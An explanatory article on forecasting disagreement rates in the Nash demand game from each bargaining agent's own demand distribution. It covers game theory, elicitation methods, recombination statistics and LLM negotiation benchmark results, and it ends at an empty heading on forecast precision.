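# Predicting how often two bargaining agents will disagree from each agent's own demands

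## Dividing a pie by simultaneous demands

The Nash demand game is a simple model of bargaining. Two players have a fixed sum to divide, and each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to the sum or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Other names for the game include "divide the dollar", "splitting a pie" and "divide the cake".

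Here the sum is always 100 and is called the *pie*. A player's *demand* is the share of the pie it claims, and a *disagreement* is any game in which the two demands total more than 100. If the players demand 55 and 40, each receives what it demanded, and the remaining 5 goes to nobody. If they demand 55 and 50, neither receives anything.

The game can represent many kinds of dispute. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, counts litigation, algorithmic trading and diplomacy as bargaining, and gives the example of two AI systems, one locked into demanding 50% of a resource and the other 70%. In his model, each side then takes an outside option, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. In the Nash demand game, the outside option is worth zero.

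How often will two particular agents disagree, and can anyone work that out without having them play each other? An *agent* is a person, or a language model together with its instructions and sampling settings. These questions call for measurement because the rules of the game do not dictate what a sensible player should demand.

### Why the rules leave the demands open

Suppose a player knows that its counterpart will demand 50. The player gets 40 if it demands 40, 50 if it demands 50 and nothing if it demands 51, so 50 is its best reply. The counterpart's best reply to a demand of 50 is also 50. When both demand 50, neither can gain by changing only its own demand, and game theorists call such a pair of demands a *Nash equilibrium*.

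Now suppose the demands are 70 and 30. If the player demanding 30 asked for 31, the total would be 101 and that player would get nothing. If it asked for 29, it would get one point less. The player demanding 70 can't gain by changing its demand either, and the same is true of both players when the demands are 99 and 1.

The best reply to a known demand is to claim exactly the remainder, so any two demands that total exactly 100 are best replies to each other. There are 101 such splits with whole-number demands and infinitely many with fractions, and the equal split is only one of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. If both players demand 100, they reach no agreement, but this is also an equilibrium because no demand earns anything against 100.

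Players can also randomise. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, mentions equilibria in which both players mix between demands of 30 and 70. A demand of 30 always succeeds and yields 30, while a demand of 70 succeeds only when the other player demands 30. A player will use both demands only if they yield the same on average, so the other player must demand 30 with probability 3/7 (70 × 3/7 = 30) and 70 with probability 4/7. Both players demand 70 with probability 16/49, so they disagree and lose the pie about 33% of the time, even though both are perfectly rational and have correct beliefs about each other.

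Reasoning further about the counterpart does not narrow down a player's demand, because the best replies alternate between the same two demands. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) shows this for the one-shot division of a pool of items. In its level-k model, a level-0 player picks a demand without considering the counterpart, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and so on. If level 0 demands 60 of 100, level 1 demands 40, level 2 demands 60 and level 3 demands 40. Zhang and Sarkar wanted games in which each level leads to a different choice, so they changed the payoffs of the Nash demand game before testing language models on it. In their version, with a pie of 20, the player with the lower demand keeps 80% of its claim when the two demands exceed the pie. This removes most of the penalty for demanding too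 much, so their results are a poor guide to demands under the ordinary rules.

Players will often ask for 50 each, but it is hard to explain why they must. One argument is that a player who does not know which side of a split it will get should choose the split with the highest expected share. But an even chance of 70 or 30 averages 50, and so does an even chance of 99 or 1, so the argument favours no particular split. Evolutionary models explain equal division somewhat better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations in which successful demands spread, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal division took over about 62% of the time. Populations can also settle into a mixture. In one run plotted in the entry, about two-thirds of the population ended up demanding four slices of a ten-slice cake and about one-third demanded six. When two members of that population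 meet at random, they will both demand six, and get nothing, about one time in nine.

To get a single solution, theorists add something to the game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) proposed two ways to do this: setting out axioms that any solution should satisfy, and modelling the negotiation itself as a game. In the version published in *Econometrica* three years later, Nash (1953) had the players commit in advance to threats they would carry out if their demands totalled more than 100. According to Rasmusen's summary, he also replaced the sharp cut-off at 100 with a gradual one, and found that the solution approaches 50–50 as the gradual cut-off gets closer to the sharp one. Rubinstein (1982) had the players alternate offers while the pie shrinks, which gives the first proposer slightly more than half. Because these results apply to modified games, finding out what a given agent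 will demand under the original rules requires observing that agent.

### Why the thing to forecast is a rate

The same agent may make different demands in the same game at different times. With a language model, the most obvious cause is random sampling. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software draws from them. A setting called the temperature controls how far the draw tends to stray from the most likely answer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games at a temperature of 1.0. Zhang and Sarkar used 0.2, which concentrates the answers. One model at those two temperatures counts as two agents, because the sampling settings are part of the agent.

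The wording of the instructions and the size of the stakes probably affect demands too. Affonso's review of earlier work cites studies in which how often language models cooperated depended on how the prompt was structured and how much was at stake. Those studies concern cooperation, not claims on a pie, so a similar effect on demands is likely but not certain.

A model's demands can also vary with its role. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer divides $100 and a responder accepts or rejects the division. The proposer's prompt calls for the amount to hand over, and the responder's prompt calls for the smallest amount the model would accept, its *acceptance threshold*. A model might well keep $60 as proposer but settle for $20 as responder, so pooling the two numbers would be a mistake.

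Even an agent that calculates perfectly can change its demand a lot when its beliefs change slightly. Suppose it believes that its counterpart will demand 50 with probability 60% and 70 otherwise. Demanding 50 yields 30 on average (50 × 0.6), and demanding 30 yields 30 for certain, so the two are equally good. The best demand becomes 50 if the probability rises to 61%, and 30 if it falls to 59%. Any phrase in the instructions that slightly shifts the agent's expectations could therefore move its demand by 20 points.

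It therefore makes more sense to predict the share of games that end in disagreement over many occasions than the outcome of a single game. Suppose one agent demands 50 four times out of five and 60 the fifth time, while its counterpart always demands 45. Only the demands of 60 lead to disagreement, so the disagreement rate is 20%.

Predicting how often two agents will disagree requires the full record of their demands, not just the averages. An agent that always demands 50 has the same average as an agent that demands 30 half the time and 70 the other half. Against a counterpart that always demands 50, the first agent never disagrees and the second disagrees in half its games. When Affonso had models play the Nash demand game against one another over 100 tokens, their average demands ranged from about 32 to 51. How often two agents that each average 45 would disagree depends on how widely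 their individual demands vary around 45.

### Measuring agents instead of pairs

An agent's *solo distribution* is how often it makes each possible demand, averaged over a stated set of opponents. The predicted disagreement rate for two agents is the probability that two demands, one drawn independently from each agent's solo distribution, total more than 100. This prediction doesn't require any games between the two agents. Its main assumption is that knowing one agent's demand in a game would tell an observer nothing about the other's.

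Forecasting disagreement from each agent's own demands takes fewer experiments than observing every pairing. Twenty agents form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairings for *cross-play* (games between two different agents) and 20 for *self-play* (games between two copies of one agent), so observing every combination takes 210 experiments. The forecast takes 20 solo measurements. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and researchers already study enough agents for this to be a burden. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) played 23 language models against one another in every combination, including self-play. Affonso ran complete cross-play for 16 of his 25 models.

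| Agents | Mixed pairs | Self-pairings | All combinations | Solo measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (as in Affonso) | 120 | 16 | 136 | 16 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 210 | 20 |
| 23 (as in Potter and colleagues) | 253 | 23 | 276 | 23 |
| 40 | 780 | 40 | 820 | 40 |

Adding an agent to a group of 20 creates 21 new combinations, including the agent paired with itself, but requires only one new solo measurement. If the two sides have different roles, such as buyer and seller, each pair of different agents must be tested twice, once in each role assignment. Twenty agents then have 400 combinations but need only 40 solo measurements, one per agent in each role.

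Each combination also needs many games. Affonso's design has five trials for each pairing in each game, which is reasonable for a broad survey but too few to estimate a rate precisely, because five one-move games can only show a disagreement rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Cost limits how many more games can be run. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, left the two commercially hosted models out of their team games because the number of calls made them too expensive.

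The saving depends on how the solo measurements are made. Playing each agent against all the others takes as much work as a full round of cross-play. To avoid that, the opponents must be few, or be scripts or written descriptions, and the forecast then depends on how closely they resemble the opponents the agent will actually meet.

An agent can disagree with its own copy, since the two share a distribution of demands but draw from it separately. An agent that always demands 60 disagrees with its copy every time. Sinishaw and colleagues tested self-play in other one-move games, with copies that knew their counterpart was the same model but had separate random seeds and no way to communicate. Copies tended to do well in games where the players gain by making the same choice. Several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible result in games where the players gain by choosing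 differently, apparently because both copies settled on the same option. The demand game has elements of both, since two copies can agree by both demanding 50 but can reach a 60–40 split only by making different demands.

### One move or several

The forecast applies directly only when each side moves once and fixes its demand before it learns the other's. Few of the available experiments on language models meet this condition. Potter and colleagues ran divide-the-dollar for five rounds and showed each player the other's choice and reasoning after every round. Affonso's prompts also contain the full history of earlier rounds. From the second round on, a demand is partly a response to the particular counterpart, so pooling all the rounds mixes an agent's own habits with those of whoever it was playing, a problem that using only first-round demands avoids.

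When two agents negotiate over a single pie through several offers, each agent's demand is no longer a single number. Suppose the pie is worth 100 points. One agent opens by asking for 70 but would accept 45, while the other opens at 60 but would accept 40. The opening claims total 130, which suggests disagreement, but the smallest acceptable shares total 85, which leaves 15 points of room for a deal. Whether the agents reach one depends on who concedes and how quickly. A forecaster must therefore specify whether "demand" means the opening claim, the last claim or the acceptance threshold, because the choice can reverse the forecast.

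DiGiovanni describes an even harder case, in which AI systems bargain through programs that take information about the other side's program as an input. In one of his examples, Alice demands 100% if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. Her demand depends on her opponent's program, so her past demands largely reflect which opponents she faced.

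## What an agent's demand distribution is and how to measure it

To measure an agent's solo distribution, an experimenter first chooses a *counterpart panel*, the set of opponents against which the agent will make its demands, and gives each opponent a weight. The weights add up to 1 and should match how often the agent will meet each kind of opponent. How often the agent makes each demand against one particular opponent is its *pair-specific distribution*. The solo distribution is the weighted average of the pair-specific distributions:

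p(d) = Σ w(c) × p(d | c)

Here w(c) is the weight of counterpart c, p(d | c) is the probability that the agent demands d against c, and the sum runs over the whole panel.

Take an invented agent that only ever demands 40, 50 or 60, and a panel of three opponents.

| Counterpart | Demands 40 | Demands 50 | Demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Neutral | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Tough | 60% | 40% | 0% |

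The solo distribution depends on the weights:

| Weights (yielding, neutral, tough) | Demands 40 | Demands 50 | Demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 39% | 51% | 10% |

Suppose we use these figures to predict how often the agent will disagree with a new counterpart that always demands 50. They disagree whenever the agent demands 60, so the forecast is 27%, 45% or 10%, depending on which figure we use. The forecasts differ even though the agent is unchanged and no new games have been run.

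Pooling all the recorded demands weights each opponent by its number of recorded games, so an opponent with 200 games counts four times as much as one with 50. Affonso's cross-play gives every opponent equal weight. That is a reasonable default, but few real agents will meet all their opponents equally often.

A model's average demand also depends on its role, the stake and the wording of the prompt, so a statement like "this model demands 55 on average" is incomplete unless it specifies these and the panel.

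### Demands, opening offers, aspirations and acceptance thresholds

People use "demand" for several different numbers, but only an agent's single sealed claim belongs in the solo distribution. Suppose two firms must divide 100 points of profit, and one of them sends an agent that hopes to get 65. That is its *aspiration*. If the talks allow several offers, the agent opens by asking for 80, since it can easily ask for less later. If the other side makes a final offer, the agent accepts 30 but refuses 29, so its acceptance threshold is 30. If each side must instead submit one sealed claim, the agent submits 55, because it can't take the claim back and thinks asking for 65 would too often leave it with nothing.

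An agent making a sealed demand has to guess what the other agent will claim. An agent responding to an offer already knows the offer, and refusing an offer of 29 leaves it with nothing. Its acceptance threshold therefore reflects its instructions or its dislike of lopsided splits, and may be far below its demand. The aspiration is the hardest of the four to observe. An experimenter can ask a language model what it hopes to get, but no payoff depends on the answer.

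These numbers can be far apart in real negotiations. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) print excerpts from TERMS-Bench, their negotiation benchmark for language models. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.6 is a seller told not to go below 49.6, and the buyer will pay up to 82.6, which leaves a pie of 33 to divide. Claude opened at 88, or 116% of the pie, and sold at 79, or 89%. If 88 had been a sealed demand, disagreement would have been certain. The floor of 49.6 is not Claude's own acceptance threshold either, because the experimenters imposed it and Claude might have turned down prices somewhat above it.

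### Ways of eliciting demands

The simplest method is to explain the game, leave out any information about the counterpart, and ask the agent for its demand. Every trial then has the same input, so any variation comes from the agent's own randomness. But to make a sensible demand, the agent has to assume something about the counterpart. A language model told only about "another player" may assume a person, a copy of itself or a textbook opponent, and the experimenter doesn't find out which. The measured distribution is therefore an average over an unknown mix of assumed opponents.

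Describing the counterpart in words ("a buyer who often walks away") lets the experimenter choose the panel and present it identically to every agent, but agents differ in how well they use the description. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini haggle with a programmed counterpart and gave them increasing amounts of information about it. In the version without messages from the counterpart, GPT-5 captured 0.558 of the available gain when it knew nothing about the program and 0.636 when the prompt included the program's rules, behaviour type, urgency and stance. With the same information, GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.201 to 0.145. When the prompt also included the counterpart's price limit, GPT-5 captured 0.967 and GPT-4o-mini 0.182. Two agents given the same description may therefore behave as if they were facing quite different opponents.

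A scripted counterpart, meaning a program that follows a fixed rule, behaves in the same way towards every agent. When each side moves only once, the agent makes its demand before it sees the script's, so an unannounced script is no different from an undescribed opponent. The script can affect the agent's demand only if the agent learns about it first, for example by reading its last ten demands against other players. All agents can read the same record, which shows the script's actual behaviour rather than someone's description of it. The agent can also learn about the script by playing several rounds against it, but then the agent's own earlier demands and payoffs become part of its prompt. Affonso tested nine frontier models in this way, with one trial against each script. Scripts are simpler than most real opponents, and a model that notices mechanical play may exploit it in a way it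 wouldn't try against other opponents.

Live counterparts are the most realistic and the hardest to control. Zhang and colleagues object to testing models against other models because the result depends on the other model's behaviour as well as the tested agent's ability. If the provider updates the counterpart, the measurement changes even though the tested agent hasn't. The objection matters less when the goal is to learn how often two named agents will disagree, because their behaviour against each other is then the thing to measure, but anyone who has the two agents play each other can count the disagreements directly.

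### Asking for replies in advance

Experimental economists often use the *strategy method*, in which a participant states in advance how they would reply to every possible move by the other side. The experimenter then applies the reply that matches the actual move. In the more common *direct-response method*, the participant sees the move before replying.

The strategy method produces far more data than direct response. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which the first player could pass the decision to the second, and only 5 of 66 did. The strategy method produced 66 replies from second players, whereas direct response would have produced 5.

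Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons between people's advance answers and what they do when the moment comes. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine were mixed. Brandts and Charness calculate that a split of sixteen to four would be unlikely if both results were equally common (p = 0.007). This is limited evidence that advance answers match behavior, because the calculation leaves out the nine mixed cases and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference (one of the sixteen had only 31 participants).

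The differences also tend to appear where they would most distort a forecast of disagreement. People punish others less under the strategy method. In a 2003 experiment by Brandts and Charness, 56% of players punished a partner who had misled them and then acted against their interests, but only 28% said in advance that they would. Rejecting a low offer is also a kind of punishment, since it costs both sides money. In an ultimatum game with a pie of 10, Oxoby and McLeish (2004) found similar overall acceptance rates, 81.5% in advance and 76.7% in direct play. When the offer was 2, however, 39% of responders accepted it in advance and none accepted it in direct play. Brandts and Charness consider these gaps large but did not have the data to test them.

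If a proposer always offered 20 out of 100, the advance answers would predict rejection 61% of the time and the direct answers 100% of the time. The survey found no treatment effect that appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. This finding helps a researcher who wants to know whether a condition makes rejection more common, but a forecaster needs the rejection rate itself.

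Another experiment in the survey had more encouraging results. Sixty people stated the smallest offer they would accept, and could try to revise their decision after seeing the actual offer. They tried to only 5.9% of the time over 60 rounds, mostly when the offer was just below their stated minimum. But they may have been reluctant to go back on a number they had just given.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the two methods to differ. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* shows that they are equivalent if the payoffs under the strategy method are an affine transformation (a rescaling plus a constant) of the payoffs in direct play. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that the usual equivalence holds for money, but people play for utility, which may include other things. The answers can differ when a decision in one situation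 affects how a person feels about another. For instance, someone might enjoy declaring that they would refuse an insulting offer, even if the offer never arrives.

The main reason for using the strategy method largely disappears with language models. Each conversation can start afresh, so an experimenter can present every offer from 0 to 100 as the actual one, as many times as the budget allows. Asking for all 101 replies in a single answer is cheaper but riskier, because the earlier replies influence the later ones and may lead the model to produce a tidy cut-off. The 29 comparisons all involved people, so they don't show whether a model's advance and direct answers agree. Checking this for a given model would take a few hundred calls.

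The strategy method also suits acceptance thresholds better than demands, because the agent replies to known offers. The closest equivalent for a simultaneous demand is to list every counterpart in the panel and ask the agent for a demand against each. Seeing the whole list might lead the agent to exaggerate the differences between counterparts, so asking about each one in a separate conversation is safer here too.

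### TERMS-Bench

TERMS-Bench is a fully worked-out version of the scripted approach. The tested model plays a buyer or a seller and bargains over a single price, typically for up to ten rounds. Its opponent is a program with a hidden *type* that has three parts: a reservation price (the worst price it will accept), an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

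In each round the program computes a probability of accepting the model's latest offer. The probability is zero if the offer is worse than the reservation price. Otherwise it rises with the quality of the offer and the program's urgency, and as the deadline approaches. If the program doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only after a certain number of rounds and if the offer is beyond its limit. If it does neither, it makes a counter-offer by moving part of the way from its previous price towards its reservation price, with some random noise. A separate language model, GPT-5.2, puts the move into words but doesn't influence it.

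Zhang and colleagues built six families of counterpart programs. Four differ in how strongly the program reacts to the tested model's recent behaviour and whether its language reveals its stance. A fifth has noisy prices, and the sixth bargains hard. In a third of the episodes no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal. Each of the 13 models played 1,800 episodes with the same random seeds, so all faced the same opponents. Three simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage each round served as a baseline.

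| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
| Program conceding 30% per round | 99.9% | 0.387 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so their disagreement rates differ little, even though some got much better prices than others. A model that demands too much at first can lower its demand over several rounds, which it couldn't do in a one-shot demand game. High deal rates in these negotiations therefore don't imply low disagreement in a one-shot game.

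Since the experimenters know the counterpart's type, they can compute what an ideal player would have earned and how far the model fell short. To find the cause of a shortfall, they give the model some of the hidden information and measure how much of the gap closes. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its shortfall after they revealed the type, so its problem lay in acting on the information. Revealing the type to Claude Opus 4.7 closed the gap entirely, which means it had fallen short because it didn't know the type. This method wouldn't work with two ordinary language models playing each other, because neither has a type that anyone can look up.

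The results also depend on the choice of panel. The share that a given model won in its deals varied across the six counterpart families about 0.43 times as much as average shares varied across models, so the counterpart mattered, but less than which model was bargaining. Among the models that opened high and conceded slowly, shares ranged from about 0.60 to 0.78 depending on the family. Twelve of the 13 models won a larger share as sellers than as buyers, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was 0.136. The headline averages give equal weight to the six families and two roles, a mixture that the designers chose and that a deployed agent is unlikely to meet.

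When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with price histories of products sold on Amazon, the ranking of eleven models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). This is good evidence that the ranking holds when the market changes, but little evidence that the results would carry over to other opponents, because the counterpart was the same program throughout.

### Sampling one prompt and sampling many prompts

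TERMS-Bench ran every episode once, at temperature 0, so its error bars reflect differences between episodes. They don't measure how much a model's offers would vary if it replayed the same episode at a higher temperature. Affonso used a higher temperature and recorded the standard deviation of demands within each trial, but over several rounds that number combines random sampling with reactions to the opponent. A cleaner measurement is to send the same prompt many times, in separate conversations, and record the first demand each time.

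Even a perfect measurement of this kind covers only one prompt. In deployment, the user's instructions, the item for sale, the currency and the preceding conversation vary from case to case. The prompts therefore form a second panel alongside the counterparts, and the weights on the prompts matter as much as the weights on the counterparts.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often an agent demands more than 50. Across all the prompts it will meet in deployment the answer is 30%, but the rate differs between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the forecaster tests m prompts, chosen at random, with n samples each, the variance of the estimate is

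B / m + W / (m × n)

where B is the variance between prompts (0.15² = 0.0225) and W is the average variance within a prompt (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.0225 = 0.1875).

With 500 samples of one prompt, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. With ten samples of each of 50 prompts, which takes the same number of calls, it is about 3 points. Someone who treats the 500 single-prompt answers as independent draws from deployment will wrongly compute a standard error of about 2 points. Those answers predict deployment only about as well as nine answers to nine different prompts. The problem is worse at temperature 0, where the 500 answers will be nearly identical and the agent will seem to have no spread.

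The 15 points in this example are invented, but there is evidence that instructions can have large effects. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated search for better negotiating instructions for GPT-5. Over 1,800 test episodes, the new instructions raised its average surplus capture from 0.674 to 0.776. The sampling error of each average was about 0.005, so the gain was about 20 standard errors. The share of episodes ending in a deal fell by about seven percentage points, from around 66%, so the model gave up roughly one feasible deal in ten. The search was designed to find a prompt that made a difference, so ordinary rewording probably has smaller effects.

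The counterpart's wording can matter too. When the same researchers removed the counterpart's messages but kept its pricing rules, Grok 4.20's share of the available gain rose from 0.588 to 0.630. There is less evidence on simultaneous demands. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality prompt in his games, but did not do so at scale.

### Demands of exactly half

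Bargainers often ask for exactly half, which puts a spike in the distribution at 50. They seem to favor exact equality in particular. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Güth and colleagues (2001) in which people proposing a division were much more likely to choose the fair option when it was exactly equal than when it was nearly equal.

Averages and smooth curves are poor summaries of a distribution with a spike. Suppose an agent demands 50 in 70% of games, 40 in 15% and 60 in 15%. Two copies of it disagree if one demands 60 and the other demands 50 or 60, which happens in 23% of games. A bell curve with the same average (50) and standard deviation (about 5.5) would give a forecast of about 50%. The curve spreads the demands of exactly 50 to both sides, so many pairs that add up to exactly the pie become pairs that slightly exceed it.

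The position of the spike matters just as much. If the same agent demanded 51 wherever it now demands 50, its average would rise by only 0.7 points, but two copies of it would disagree in 72% of games. An experimenter should therefore record the exact demand, without rounding it or grouping it into ranges such as 46–55.

An agent's average demand puts only a loose limit on how often it demands exactly half. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the pie on average in Affonso's games. A model that averaged 41% could have demanded exactly half up to 82% of the time, if it demanded nothing the rest of the time. Affonso's round-by-round data are public, so anyone can count how often each model demanded exactly half in the first round.

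A spike in an agent's demands with a pie of 100 may not appear with other pies. For example, seven indivisible items can't be split equally, so an agent that would have asked for half must ask for three or four. If two such agents both ask for four, they get nothing.

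## Combining two distributions into a forecast of disagreement

The *solo forecast* combines the solo distributions of two agents, A and B, into a predicted disagreement rate. If A demands x, the two disagree whenever B demands more than 100 − x. To compute the forecast, take each demand that A makes, multiply its probability by the chance that B demands too much to fit alongside it, and add up the results:

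θ = Σ a(x) × P(B demands more than 100 − x)

Here θ is the forecast, a(x) is the probability that A demands x, and the sum runs over all of A's demands. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if A's and B's demands are independent.

Suppose A demands 50, 60 or 70 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B demands 40, 50 or 60 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| A's demand | Probability | Demands by B that are too high | Their probability | Product |
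|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 50, 60 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.27, so the forecast is that A and B will disagree in 27% of their games. Starting from B's demands gives the same total (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.10).

If demands can take any value, an integral replaces the sum:

θ = ∫ f(x) × [1 − G(100 − x)] dx

where f is the probability density of A's demands and G(y) is the probability that B demands y or less. For instance, suppose both agents are equally likely to demand any amount between 30 and 60. Plotted against each other, their demands fill a square with sides of 30. The total exceeds 100 only in one corner, a right triangle with two sides of 20, so the forecast is 200/900, or 22%. For agents that often demand exactly half, the sum is the safer version.

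### Why average demands are not enough

In the example, the forecast rate of disagreement is 27%, even though A's average demand is 54 and B's is 46. If the agents always demanded those amounts, the total would be exactly 100 and they would never disagree.

Other agents with the same averages could disagree almost every time. Suppose A always demands 54, while B demands 47 in 46 games out of 47 and 0 in the remaining one. B still averages 46, but the two disagree in 98% of games. The averages don't show this because low demands offset high ones in an average, but a total of 54 in one game does not prevent disagreement in another where the total is 101.

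Knowing the standard deviations as well (about 6.6 for both agents) doesn't help much. Two bell curves with these averages and standard deviations would give a forecast of 50% disagreement, because they leave out the 38% of pairs of demands that total exactly 100.

### The edge at exactly half

Two agents that always demand 50 never disagree, but if both always demand 51 instead, they disagree every time. When both agents always make the same demand, no other one-point increase changes the disagreement rate. For example, the rate would stay the same if both moved from 30 to 49, or from 51 to 90.

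Even if each agent only occasionally demands just over half, the two can disagree often because either one can cause the disagreement. If each agent demands 51 one time in ten and 50 otherwise, they disagree in 19% of games. If each demands 51 half the time and 50 otherwise, they disagree in 75%.

The forecast has a similar edge wherever one agent's common demands are the exact remainder of the other's. In the running example, B often demands 40 or 50 when A demands 60 or 50. Raising all of B's demands by one point would increase the forecast from 27% to 65%, while lowering them all by one point would leave it unchanged. Small measurement errors can therefore change the forecast greatly or not at all, depending on their direction.

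The rule for totals of exactly 100 matters for the same reason. If agreement required a total below 100, the disagreement rate in the running example would again be 65%.

### One offer against one acceptance threshold

The same calculation works when one agent makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. A proposer who offers 40 is claiming 60, and the deal fails if the responder's acceptance threshold is above 40. The threshold therefore takes the place of B's demand:

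rejection rate = Σ P(offer is o) × P(threshold is above o)

Suppose a proposer offers 50 with probability 0.6, 40 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.1. The responder's threshold is 10, 30, 40 or 50, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The responder therefore never rejects 50, rejects 40 with probability 0.1 and rejects 20 with probability 0.7. The forecast rate of disagreement is (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.7), or 10%. Most of the rejections come from the offer of 20, which the proposer rarely makes. Comparing only the averages would miss these rejections, because the average offer (44) is above the average threshold (28).

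A language model may not have a stable threshold. It might accept 30 in one conversation and refuse 35 in the next. In that case, the experimenter can replace P(threshold is above o) with the share of conversations in which the model rejected an offer of o. The formula still works even if the model rejects a higher offer more often than a lower one.

### Recombining recorded demands

In practice, an experimenter has two lists of recorded demands rather than known probabilities. *Recombination* means pairing every demand on A's list with every demand on B's list and counting the pairs that total more than 100. Fifty demands from each agent make 2,500 pairs. Suppose A demanded 50 thirty-five times, 60 ten times and 70 five times, while B demanded 40 twenty-five times, 50 twenty times and 60 five times. Then 675 of the 2,500 pairs, or 27%, total more than 100. Putting the observed frequencies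 into the formula gives the same result.

Experimental economists developed recombination for people who had actually played against each other. In *Ideal Bootstrapping and Exact Recombination*, Bergstrom, Bergstrom and Garratt (2009) explain that it is legitimate in a sealed-bid auction because each person would have bid the same amount in any other group. Bidders can't communicate, and each submits one bid without seeing the others. Counting only the groups that formed throws away information about the groups that could have formed. Bergstrom and colleagues trace the idea to an ultimatum game studied by Mitzkewitz and Nagel in 1993 and a matching game studied by Mehta and colleagues in 1994.

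Reiley and Mullin (2000) formalised the idea in *Recombinant Estimation for Normal-Form Games, with Applications to Auctions and Bargaining* and showed how to compute standard errors. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the work in 2006. They applied the method to a two-player sealed-bid auction and a two-player ultimatum game. In these applications, recombination improved precision as much as enlarging the sample by 40% to 200% would have. They expected larger gains in games with three or more players, where there are many more ways to form groups.

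Recombination requires each player's full strategy, so responders in an ultimatum game must answer by the strategy method. In direct play, a responder who accepts an offer of 40 reveals only that their threshold is 40 or lower.

In *Revisiting gender differences in ultimatum bargaining*, Li, Qin and Houser asked each of 493 pairs of people in the United States and China to divide $20. The proposer entered an offer while the responder entered the smallest acceptable offer, and neither saw the other's number until the end. The players' labels revealed their gender in some sessions and were just numbers in others. The researchers report rejection rates for the pairs that played and for all the pairs that could have formed.

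| Pairs | Pairs that played | Rejections in play | Rejections after recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 244 | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| China, all | 249 | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| United States, man offering to a man | 46 | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| China, man offering to someone of unknown gender | 35 | 28.6% | 21.9% |

The two rates are close in the large groups and differ most in the small ones. In the last row, ten of the 35 offers failed. These proposers didn't know the responder's gender, so Li and colleagues could match each of them with all 72 Chinese responders from the sessions with numbered labels, making 2,520 pairs. The failure rate across these pairs was almost seven percentage points lower, which suggests that some of the 35 proposers had been unlucky in the responders they faced.

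The gain in precision also varied. For proposers' average earnings, recombination left the standard error unchanged at $0.12 among American men offering to women. Among Chinese men offering to men, it cut the standard error from $0.23 to $0.12, a reduction that would otherwise have required more than three times as many pairs.

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues used Reiley and Mullin's formula for the standard error, and simulations suggest that this formula gives values that are too small on average. The recombined rate itself is a *U-statistic*, an estimate that averages some function over every possible combination of the observations. It is therefore right on average, has the smallest variance of any estimate that is right on average, and has a simple standard error for large samples. In the same simulations, this large-sample standard error performed better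 than the original one.

### Counting ties

Recombination is closely related to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which most statistical software can compute. The statistic counts how often a number from one list exceeds a number from another. Here, the first list contains A's demands, and the second contains the amount each of B's demands leaves for A, so a demand of 40 is entered as 60. A and B disagree when A's demand exceeds what B leaves.

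The usual version counts each tie as half, but a tie in the demand game means that the two demands total exactly 100, which is full agreement. In the running example, A's demand exceeds what B leaves in 27% of pairs and equals it in 38%. Software that counts half of the ties would report a disagreement rate of 27 + 19 = 46% instead of 27%.

If all the demands are whole numbers, subtracting B's demands from 100.5 instead of 100 removes the ties. Every pair that totals exactly 100 then counts as agreement, and the software gives 27%. The p-value usually reported with the statistic is irrelevant because it concerns whether the two lists differ, not how often the agents disagree.

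After the half-point shift, a forecaster can also use the Mann–Whitney statistic's standard error, though some versions are unreliable in small samples. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, show that several common variance estimates are biased by an amount that depends on the unknown distributions. They derive an unbiased estimator that remains valid when many observations have the same value. This suits bargaining data, in which an agent may make the same demand dozens of times.

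### How precise the forecast is

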